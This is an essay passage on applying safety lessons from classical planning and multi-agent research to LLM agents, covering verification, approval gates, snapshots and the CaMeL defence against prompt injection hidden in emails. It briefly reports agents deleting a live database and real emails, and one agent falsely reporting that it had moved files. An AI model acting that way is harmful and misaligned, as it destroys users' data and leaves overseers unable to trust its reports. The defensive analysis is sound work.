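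Approval requests also interrupt people, and the Electric Elves researchers counted every interruption as a loss. A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless steps will probably stop reading the requests, so an agent that asks only before the few dangerous steps is more likely to get a considered answer. The program around the model has to pause the agent at those steps, because "Confirm before acting" in a prompt works only if the model follows it.

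### Can anyone write the constraints for an open-ended task?

Leike and colleagues were right that nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) likewise treats incomplete models as inevitable for systems that work outside controlled settings. People also leave a lot out when they give instructions. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) warns that untrained users may expect a planner to fill in the gaps with common sense, especially if it takes its goals from ordinary language.

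LLM agents have partly weakened this objection because they fill in many of the gaps. A current model can infer without a rule that people don't want their vases broken, and it will usually recognise that data without a backup is valuable. So a developer can write fixed constraints for the few things whose loss would be serious, such as live databases, backups and payments, and leave the many minor harms to the model's judgement.

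But an agent can't tell from general knowledge which of two similarly named databases is live. Somebody who knows the system has to mark the live one before the agent starts, just as somebody had to write Weld and Etzioni's constraint about tape. That is far less work than describing the whole system in logic.

Restore constraints are now much easier to enforce. Weld and Etzioni's planner had to work out a clean-up step for each thing it disturbed. A modern computer can take a snapshot of a disk or database before the agent starts and return to it afterwards, even if nobody knows what the agent changed. Lemkin got the data back this way. Unlike an explicit constraint, a snapshot also covers damage that no one predicted.

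Restoring a snapshot also undoes the useful work done since it was taken, including other people's, so frequent snapshots are better than a single one at the start. Restoring also affects only the system the snapshot covers. It can't recall an email, reverse a payment or undo a break-in at another company, so a developer has to block those actions or have a person approve them first.

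## Can an agent be tested or verified before it is used?

A developer who sets up permissions and approval steps for an agent still has to check that they work, preferably before the agent has access to anything valuable. The usual way is to run the agent many times and look for mistakes. This can miss serious errors even after thousands of runs, so researchers working on earlier planning and multi-agent systems also developed methods that cover every possible run of a program, or every step of a plan. Nobody can yet apply these methods to an LLM's weights, but they can be applied to the software around the model, which is an ordinary program.

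### A deadlock in space

In May 1999 NASA let an AI program called the Remote Agent control a spacecraft, Deep Space 1. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, call this the first operational use of AI in space flight. One part of the program made plans, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the executive, carried out the plans by sending commands. The Remote Agent took over on a Monday morning. SpaceDaily reported that the next morning it failed to shut down the ion engine when it should have; the executive had stopped issuing commands.

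Two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, a situation called a *deadlock*. Task A was meant to sleep only if it had no new signal from task B, so it checked a counter of B's signals first.

| Step | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks the counter and finds no new signal | |
| 2 | | sends a signal, which raises the counter |
| 3 | goes to sleep until B's next signal | |
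| 4 | | waits for a signal from A |

B's signal is lost only if it comes in the short gap between A's check and A's sleep. A would have noticed the change in the counter if the signal had come before the check, and would have been woken by a signal that came after it fell asleep. Making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt prevents the loss.

More than 300 hours of testing had not exposed the error. Nicola Muscettola, a member of the experiment team, told the journalist John McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. An error that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of appearing in 3,000 runs, so this was good evidence that the error was rarer than one in 1,000 in the test laboratory. But the timing of tasks depends heavily on the computer and on what else it is doing, so the error could still be more common in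 flight.

NASA had included a single command that could switch off the Remote Agent, and the deadlock never endangered the spacecraft. The team found the cause within a day and completed the remaining objectives in a new run that Friday. They also wrote a patch, but mission managers chose not to upload it because they judged that it needed more testing and that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

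### What the model checker had covered

Two years earlier, Havelund's group had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive. They used a *model checker*, a program that takes a description of some software and a property that should always hold. The checker starts from the initial state, tries every next step of every task, and continues until it finds no new states. If the property fails anywhere, it prints the steps that led there. This takes much less work than running every possible order of events. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but if all that matters is how far each task has got, there are only 11 × 11 = 121 states to visit.

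In 1997 the group checked the core of the executive, about 3,000 lines of code. They first spent 12 person-weeks rewriting it by hand as a 500-line model that left out most details. The checking took about a week, and a typical run finished within 20 seconds. It exposed five errors, four of which depended on unlucky timing. The executive's programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

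After the flight, the group tried to find the new error without being told where it was. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines on Friday. By Sunday morning, another team had modelled them and found the deadlock with the checker. They had an advantage because some of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why nobody caught the error before launch. The 1997 project was a trial of the method and lacked the resources to check the whole executive, and the programmers wrote the faulty code after the project ended. The earlier result was correct, but it applied only to the code the group modelled. Developers of LLM agents face the same difficulty more often, since they regularly replace the model, reword the prompt or add a tool.

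### How many ways can a BDI agent behave?

The Remote Agent's error arose because two tasks ran at the same time. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) examined how hard a BDI agent is to test even when it does one thing at a time, measuring the difficulty by the number of different paths a run can take.

Suppose a goal has two plans, each a single action, a or b. If the agent gives up when a plan fails, there are two successful runs. Most BDI systems instead try another plan, which adds two more successful runs, one where a fails and b works and one where b fails and a works. In two other runs, both actions fail.

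Now consider a larger goal with two plans. Each plan consists of an action, a subgoal, an action, a subgoal and a final action, and each subgoal is a copy of the small goal. Such a plan can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at any of its five steps:

| The plan fails at | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| the first action | 1 |
| the first subgoal | 2 |
| the second action | 4 |
| the second subgoal | 4 × 2 = 8 |
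| the last action | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| **Total** | **31** |

The larger goal succeeds if the first plan the agent tries works (2 × 16 = 32 runs), or if that plan fails and the other works (2 × 31 × 16 = 992 runs), for a total of 1,024 successful runs. With one more level of goals, the total exceeds six trillion.

| Levels of goals | Actions in the tree | Successful runs without retries | Successful runs with retries | Failed runs with retries |
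|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 62 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 18 trillion |

Trying only the successful runs of the three-level tree would take about 200 years at a thousand tests a second. A conventional program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and usually far fewer. Winikoff and Cranefield also counted paths for an agent with 57 goals that Daimler had built to manage a business process. It had between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ successful runs, depending on how many actions they assumed each plan contained.

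Retries also make the agent much more reliable. Suppose a three-level tree has three plans for each goal and three subgoals in each plan, and every action has a 5% chance of failing. The agent then fails to reach its top goal 72% of the time without retries, but only 0.8% of the time with them. These figures assume failures are independent, which is optimistic, since a network outage would stop every plan that uses the network.

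Testing every path is stricter than the usual practice of trying each branch of a program at least once, which takes far fewer tests. Winikoff and Cranefield defend the stricter standard because a failed plan may already have changed the world, so the next plan starts from a different situation. The Remote Agent supports their view, since its faulty loop had run many times on Earth and only the order of events was new.

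### Proving what an agent will choose

A model checker can cover far more runs than a tester can, but it needs a description of everything that might happen, and nobody can describe the whole physical world. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) therefore proves a weaker property, □B¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments" and B means "the agent believes". This says that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, whereas the stronger □¬bad says that nothing bad ever happens. The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe.

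The AJPF checker runs the agent's actual code, so nobody has to rewrite it as a model. Whenever the agent acts, the checker tries every combination of new beliefs that the researchers have allowed, including those the agent would have if the action failed.

One of their agents controlled a satellite that had to take up a position in a formation and switch to a spare fuel line if a thruster failed.

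| What the agent eventually believes | Assumptions | Thrusters that may fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is in position | Planning and moving succeed | none | 33 | 10 seconds |
| It is in position, or a thruster is broken | Planning succeeds | all three | 16,609 | 79 minutes |
| It is in position | Planning, moving and switching fuel lines succeed, and the agent never has to give up on a thruster | one | 2,890 | 7 minutes |

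The checking exposed errors that simulations and tests on a physical model had missed. For example, the program didn't handle a thruster that reported a fault again just after the agent had fixed it. The researchers added plans for such cases.

The table also shows that the method quickly reaches its limits. For the last property, allowing the other two thrusters to fail made the problem too large to check in a reasonable time, although the agent had only a few beliefs.

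These results also don't show that the satellite will be in position. That would require a separate proof that its sensors are right. Gemini CLI, the coding agent that lost a user's files, reported that it had moved them successfully. A BDI agent that made the same mistake would still satisfy the property "eventually believes that the files have moved". But Dennis and colleagues state their assumptions, so an engineer can test the sensors and fuel lines separately.

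Researchers still use this approach. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it for BDI agents in dangerous places, and notes that checking an agent before it starts work doesn't slow it down. Developers could also translate the proved properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic could confirm that these are the properties they want.

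### Checking the plan instead of the planner

Even if nobody can verify a planning program, a developer can check each plan before the agent carries it out. The validator VAL starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions before applying its effects, and checks the goal at the end. A simple plan of a thousand steps needs a thousand quick checks, however hard the plan was to find.

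Plans with continuous change take more work. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, give the example of a condition that must hold throughout an action:

t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for t between 0 and 3

The expression is about −0.44 halfway through the first unit of time, although it equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end. Checking only the start and end would miss this, so VAL has to calculate where the expression crosses zero.

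Howey and colleagues also used VAL in a space operations project in which people wrote the plans. VAL found the flaws and suggested repairs, and the planners tried again. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes much the same arrangement with an LLM as the planner. The LLM suggests a plan, a checker tests it, and the LLM uses the errors to revise it until it passes or the attempts run out.

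If an LLM produces a valid plan 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of producing a plan that passes verification within five attempts. In the other 17% of cases the user gets no plan, which is usually much better than getting an invalid one. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that in some domains, a smaller and cheaper model did at least as well as o1 when its plans were checked and retried in this way.

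The guarantee requires a checker that never accepts an invalid plan. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) warns that when LLMs check their own answers, they reject some correct ones and accept some wrong ones. If the checker in this example accepted every valid plan but also a fifth of the invalid ones, about 32% of the plans it accepted would be invalid. VAL could also contain mistakes. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that optimisations in its code make it hard to tell whether it follows the intended rules of the planning language. They built another validator and proved it correct with a theorem prover.

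Even a perfect validator checks a plan only against the description it receives. If the description doesn't mention that a payroll script needs a certain column, VAL will accept a plan that renames the column. Some requirements, such as tact in a letter of condolence, have no reliable checker.

### What can anyone verify about an LLM agent?

AJPF can check a BDI agent because the agent has a finite set of plans and stores its beliefs where the checker can read them. An LLM has no such store. It also accepts any text as input, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token messages.

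For the model itself, developers therefore have to rely mainly on tests, which give only statistical evidence. To be 95% confident that an agent deletes the wrong thing in fewer than one run in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without a mistake, all resembling real use. Each new version of the model would have to be tested again. Winikoff and Cranefield reached a similar conclusion about BDI agents, and compared the agents to pilots and surgeons. An examiner can certify a pilot but can't guarantee that the pilot will never make a mistake, so the system around the pilot needs precautions such as a co-pilot.

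The harness, the program that carries out the model's requests, is easier to verify than the model. Dennis and colleagues had the checker try every sensor report they had allowed, rather than predicting what the satellite's sensors would report. A developer can treat the LLM in the same way by assuming that it may request anything at any time. For example, the developer could check that a harness permits deletions from a database only when the backup is current, whatever the LLM requests.

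| The model requests | If the backup is current | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| an edit | the edit runs, and the backup is now out of date | the edit runs |
| a backup | the backup runs | the backup runs and, if it succeeds, is now current |
| a deletion | the deletion runs | the harness refuses |

These six cases cover conversations of any length, and no deletion runs without a current backup in any of them. The result holds for any model and prompt, provided that the backup command reports success correctly, nobody else edits the database, and the agent can reach the database only through the harness.

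This method can show that certain things never happen, but not that the agent will finish its job. For example, a model that never requests a backup will never delete anything, even when it should. The proofs about the satellite could show that something would eventually happen because the checker had access to the agent's plans.

Nowaczyk describes a fuller design for an agent that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the model may propose reducing the vehicle's power. The harness checks the command's format and preconditions and tries it in a simulation. It then permits only a reversible change within fixed limits, and passes the case to a person if any check fails. Nowaczyk presents this as design advice and does not measure how well it works.

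*AgentSpec* (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, tests a system that checks an agent's actions against rules written by a developer. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user before the agent deletes a file outside the project folder. The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and took only milliseconds to check. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for simulated household robots, 96% of the actions they flagged were dangerous, but they caught only 71% of the dangerous actions.

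Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues went further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which deals with malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages. In their system, CaMeL, one LLM sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. Another LLM extracts information from the emails but can't call any tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against fixed policies. A hidden instruction therefore can't add a step to the program. With this guarantee, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a simulated office, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

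CaMeL's guarantee depends on an old idea from classical planning, that the agent should have a complete plan before it acts. This requirement has a familiar drawback. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, CaMeL can't write the right program, because it has to write it before reading the email.

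## Were the safety lessons lost, and why?

CaMeL makes a complete plan before it acts, as STRIPS did, but this similarity doesn't show whether its designers took the idea from planning research or arrived at it independently. Several veterans of multi-agent research complain that people who build LLM agents have ignored decades of relevant work and are re-solving the same problems. The evidence partly supports this complaint. Many old ideas have reappeared in LLM agents, usually with no documented link to the original and often only in research prototypes. But some of the older work failed because of its own problems, as its researchers had often said.

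### The charge of neglect

The most detailed version of the complaint is *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a NeurIPS 2025 position paper by La Malfa and colleagues. They argue that research on teams of LLMs has borrowed the term "multi-agent system" without engaging with what the older field learned.

They classified the environments in 112 papers that tested such teams. Most were predictable, changed in discrete steps and consisted of text. They also looked for papers in which agents act *asynchronously*, each at its own pace instead of in turns, and found 22. For comparison, a public list of papers on LLM agents had more than 1,400 entries. Finally, they examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, which appears only when agents interact. Only a few defined a way to measure it.

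These counts cover what the papers studied, so they can't show what the researchers had read. A researcher may choose a predictable environment to keep an experiment simple, as planning researchers did with stacks of blocks. La Malfa and colleagues say that large companies' agent frameworks cite only machine learning research, but the documents they point to are guides and announcements for developers, which rarely review a field's history. They also cite the MAST study as evidence of poor coordination, although the most common of those coordination failures involves only one agent.

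Botti argues that the new label "agentic AI" obscures earlier research. By 2010, Botti writes, researchers had "partially solved" the problems of coordinating several AI programs, and a European research programme was studying how agents could negotiate, argue and build trust. A developer who searches for "agentic AI" won't find a 2005 paper that uses the term "multi-agent system" instead.

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, list ten concepts from earlier agent research and judge how far current agents use them. They rate six, including negotiation, trust and social norms, as missing or hardly used, and the other four as rudimentary. The ratings are their own judgements, not based on a sample of systems. In one of their examples, an agent has to arrange a meeting with a particular person, finds that the person is busy, and books a meeting with somebody else. They partly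 blame their own research community, which they say "failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

Michael Wooldridge, a co-author of the NeurIPS paper, was more cheerful in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a keynote at the older field's main conference. He writes in the abstract that LLMs have given "new life to our old dream", and gives the example of Google DeepMind's co-Scientist, a team of agents organised just as researchers had imagined decades earlier. In the abstract, he also asks what lessons the older research offers, but doesn't accuse anyone of ignoring them.

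Most of these critics made their careers in the field they say others neglect. They may still be right, but this is a reason to look for evidence that depends less on their judgement.

### What do citations show?

There seems to be no published count of how often papers on LLM agents cite the older planning and multi-agent literature. Such a count would be the most direct test of whether the safety lessons were lost. The nearest evidence is about citation habits in AI generally.

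In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) studied about 71,500 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced LLMs. About 62% of the works these papers cited were from the previous five years, and only 17% were more than ten years old. Growth alone would produce a similar pattern, without any forgetting, in a field whose output had always grown by 20% a year and whose researchers chose what to cite at random from everything published so far.

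| | From the previous five years | More than ten years old |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited in NLP papers | 62% | 17% |
| Random choice in a field growing by 20% a year | 60% | 16% |

The percentages alone therefore can't show that researchers neglect older work, but the change over time is more informative. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found that the average age of works cited in AI papers fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022, which they attribute to how quickly AI research produces new knowledge. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, compared 20 fields using about 240 million papers and found that the decline was strongest in NLP and machine learning. Growth in the number of papers didn't directly account for it.

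So AI researchers probably read less old work than they used to, even allowing for the field's growth. But these studies mostly cover the years before LLM agents became popular, and they treat all old papers alike, so they can't show whether authors skipped something useful.

A recent biology study shows how to measure the gap directly. Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026), in *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, used an LLM to sort papers that simulate populations of individuals, such as animals or cells, and then counted citations between subfields. The share of citations that stayed within the subfield was 83% in ecology, 81% in epidemiology and 69% in cancer research, although the mathematics is largely the same in all three. Ecologists also had their own name for the method. Some of this separation is reasonable, since an ecologist has more use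 for facts about animals than about tumours. A similar study of LLM agents would also have to allow for some reasonable separation between fields.

### Testing the charge against actual systems

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared mechanisms instead of citations. They searched eight general frameworks for LLM agents and 42 more specialised systems for mechanisms similar to those in ten older designs for intelligent programs, including BDI. For each match, they asked whether the newer system inherited the mechanism and how much of it the system actually carries out.

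Their answers to the first question fall into four classes. The table counts the 19 matches in their fullest list.

| Class | What it means | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| E1, documented lineage | The newer source credits the older design with the mechanism | 1 |
| E2, structural migration | The newer system has a similar stored state and control rule, but its source gives no such credit | 4 |
| E3, functional approximation | The newer system solves the same problem but works differently inside | 13 |
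| E4, structural convergence | The parts and connections look alike, with no evidence of influence | 1 |

The second scale runs from D0 to D4. For example, an agent should stop trying to buy a train ticket when the user cancels the trip.

- D0: the agent's documentation mentions "commitment".
- D1: the agent has a command for setting a goal.
- D2: the program stores each goal together with the reason for it.
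- D3: when the trip is cancelled, the program drops the goal.
- D4: the program also learns from earlier cancellations how often to check.

Eighteen of the 19 matches reach D3 or D4, so the older ideas have come back as working mechanisms. Only one of the matches is documented as drawing on the original work.

The exception is commitment. One hybrid system runs an LLM inside a BDI program, and its designers say where the structure comes from. Other systems handle only part of commitment. Devil's Advocate makes an agent reflect on its plan and backtrack if necessary, but keeps no lasting record of the agent's commitments. Fan and Lan found no reusable component that decides when an agent should continue, reconsider, delegate, suspend or abandon a goal.

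Fan and Lan compared how LLM agents recover from failure with Soar, a 1980s design that treats getting stuck as a special event. When Soar can't choose its next step, it opens a separate subproblem, returns the answer to the main task, and stores what it learned as a new rule so that it won't get stuck in the same way again. In LLM agents, these pieces are spread across separate systems. PALADIN classifies a tool's error and chooses a suitable recovery. Shepherd lets an agent return to an earlier point and try another branch. Reflexion uses feedback on a failed attempt to change the next one. None of the three credits Soar, according to Fan and Lan's classification, and no system they reviewed combines all the pieces.

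One person assigned the classes, and no second coder checked them independently, so Fan and Lan call them provisional. A missing credit doesn't prove independent discovery, since designers may have picked up an idea from a textbook or a colleague. The review also recorded the deepest example it found of each mechanism, so it shows what somebody has built, often as a prototype, but provides little evidence about the agents most people use. The ten older designs are mostly models of how a mind works and don't include STRIPS, the contract net or joint intentions, so the review tests only part of the complaint.

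### Inherited, rediscovered and unused lessons

The safety lessons have had different fates, and the table gives one documented example of each.

| What happened | Lesson | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | An agent should be able to withdraw everything that rested on a mistaken belief | The designers of DEEPREWIND, a layer for research agents, trace their method to work from the 1970s |
| Rediscovered | A goal leaves out most of the things an agent shouldn't damage | Klassen and colleagues took this problem from a 2016 machine learning paper and didn't cite Weld and Etzioni's article of 1994 |
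| Unused | An agent needs explicit rules for when to keep, suspend or drop a goal | Fan and Lan found no reusable component with a full set of such rules |

The second example shows that a field can forget its own work within thirty years. Klassen and colleagues were planning researchers, as were Weld and Etzioni, which makes it hard to blame a gap between two communities.

In other cases, researchers seem to have inherited some ideas and rediscovered others. GraSP, a system in Fan and Lan's review, represents an agent's skills as steps with preconditions and effects. It checks each step, tries a limited repair if one fails, and makes a new plan if that fails too. PLANEX and SIPE had already done much of this for robots. Fan and Lan compare GraSP with an older design called ICARUS and treat the similarity as convergence. But "precondition" and "effect" are terms from classical planning, so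 GraSP's designers probably inherited the parts and worked out the combination themselves.

Some researchers know the older work and set it aside. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) cites KAOS and Tropos, two older methods for working out what an agent must do from the goals it should serve. It treats the engineering problem as new because those methods assume that an engineer writes the agent's reasoning by hand. This is a fair reason to drop the parts about reasoning, but a weaker one for dropping the parts about goals, since somebody still has to find out what users want and which of their wishes conflict.

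### Why did so little carry over?

The research communities have separate conferences and journals. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* notes that three groups of researchers have worked on agents for the Web and publish in different places. It also reports that papers on agent communication languages peaked at about 44 in every 100,000 computer science publications in 2003, while papers on "agentic AI" reached about 807 in every 100,000 in the first five months of 2026. The two search phrases aren't equally broad, so the ratio means little, but most people now writing about agents have probably never been to a multi-agent conference.

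Multi-agent systems researchers haven't done much to connect their own tools to LLMs. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which connects LLMs to an older agent programming language called ASTRA, cites a recent survey that found little work of this kind. The closest comparable proposal, for a platform called JadexV, had not been implemented.

A second explanation is that the lessons came with software that few people wanted. Bădică and colleagues describe MYCIN, an early program that diagnosed blood infections at least as well as human experts but, like other systems of its kind, relied on rules written by people. LLMs removed most of the work of writing such rules, so developers had little reason to learn the older toolkits. Bădică and colleagues add that some of these toolkits have fallen behind current software engineering standards. The rules for dropping a goal or checking an effect didn't depend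 on hand-written medical knowledge, but developers who never used the toolkits wouldn't have come across them.

Commercial speed probably mattered as well. MCP and A2A came out only five months apart, and payment companies and standards bodies soon followed. Developers under that pressure usually build whatever works and deal with failures as they appear. This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about what developers read or why. Fan and Lan suggest a related reason that also applies to researchers. Benchmarks usually test one component at a time, such as an agent's memory or its scheduler, so a rule that connects several components, such as one that makes the agent reconsider its goal after a failed step, may not improve any single score.

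### The bitter lesson

Researchers who accepted the argument of Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* had a principled reason to ignore the older work, which was full of hand-written rules. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that use more computation eventually win. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

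LLM agents have largely supported Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson". Frontier models now solve planning tasks about as well as the best classical planners, without anyone having written the rules they use. But Sutton named learning and search as two general methods that benefit from more computation, and classical planners work by search. His argument therefore counts much more against hand-written descriptions of the world than against planning algorithms.

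Sutton's argument also concerns how to make programs more capable, while many of the older safety lessons concern what a program is allowed to do. A rule that an agent can delete data only if a backup exists doesn't make the agent better at its job. A more capable model may follow the rule more reliably, or even think of it unprompted. But it can't work out from more computation alone which of a company's databases is live, or what its partner has seen but not reported. Sutton's argument is a good reason to expect hand-built reasoning to lose, but it hardly justifies doing without permissions, checks and duties to inform.

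### The older field had its own hype

Researchers complained that agent developers were redoing earlier work before LLM agents existed. In 1998, Wooldridge and Jennings wrote in *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development* that these developers were "needlessly repeating the same mistakes". Managers had read forecasts that agents would bring in 2.6 billion dollars by 2000, and started projects without knowing what they wanted agents for. Wooldridge and Jennings saw no evidence that using agents had made any system easier to build.

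Their warnings came from about ten years of experience, and they admitted that the support was anecdotal. Several of them fit recent events closely.

| Pitfall | In the 1990s | A similar case with LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing buzzwords with concepts | Developers called many different programs "BDI" | Companies present "agentic AI" as a new idea |
| Confusing prototypes with systems | Developers took a demonstration with a few agents for a reliable product | An email agent worked on a small test inbox, then deleted messages from a real one |
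| Not exploiting concurrency | One agent worked while the others waited for its results | Many LLM teams work through a fixed sequence |
| Not using existing technology | Developers rebuilt what databases and other standard software already offered | Replit made the separation of development and live databases automatic only after its agent had deleted a live one |

The last pitfall is one that agent researchers fell into themselves. In the 1990s they were the newcomers, and they ignored researchers in databases and distributed computing. *Pitfalls of Agent Development* (Vidal, 2003) outlines a later version of the list, from Wooldridge's 2002 textbook. That version includes wanting your own architecture, ignoring standards and using too much AI.

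Hendler (2007), in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, observed that there had been plenty of research and talk about agents but few real-world implementations. In the next issue of the same magazine, McBurney and Luck (2007), in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, replied that agent technologies were everywhere. Both could be right if companies had used the techniques without calling the results agents. Luck later co-wrote the NeurIPS paper with La Malfa.

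By 2020 some of the field's own leaders agreed with Hendler. In *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!*, Dignum and Dignum (2020) looked back on more than 25 years in the field and concluded that agents had not delivered on their promise in online commerce, web services, games or social simulation. Outsiders had no agent platform they could readily use, and the BDI model seemed to work well only for very specific problems. In a video game, for example, it could give a character goals, but nobody had worked out how to connect those goals to the character's physical movements. They also noted that research on agent communication languages had disappeared. Five years later, they recommended bringing back formal meanings for messages in LLM agent systems.

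### Would the neglected work have helped?

Developers of LLM agents may have lost little by ignoring older agents if those agents failed even for the people who designed them. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* supports this argument. It concludes that the main obstacle was the agents themselves, which couldn't reason generally enough to make complicated standards worth adopting. LLMs fixed that problem, which better protocols would not have done.

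La Malfa and colleagues take the reply seriously, acknowledging that most practical jobs may need only a program that hands out tasks in a fixed order, and that better models may overcome the problems with memory and ambiguous language. They answer one version of it with results from a method that prunes unnecessary messages between LLM agents. The method cut the text the agents used by between 28% and 73% without any formal language, but it required expensive training that didn't carry over to new tasks. This shows that ordinary language is costly for large teams, but not that KQML would be cheaper once developers had agreed on what every term means.

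How much an old remedy would help depends largely on how much someone has to specify before using it. A shared vocabulary for all agents requires agreement on a huge number of terms, which is why ignoring FIPA probably did little harm. A rule that no member can end a team's work without telling the others takes a few lines of code and applies to almost any task, as does a check that a folder exists before moving files into it.

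Dignum and Dignum (2025) propose a middle course, in which a traditional agent lets an LLM handle the details of each complex action, then checks that the action had the expected result. This suits a task such as booking a flight, where a programmer can say in advance what a correct booking looks like. For an open-ended request, somebody has to specify the expected result each time, so the old shortage of hand-written knowledge is a problem again.

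Some of the old safety lessons would have helped, but developers didn't always need the agent literature to learn them. Weld and Etzioni's constraints would have protected the database that Replit's agent deleted, and so would the ordinary practice of keeping development work separate from live data.
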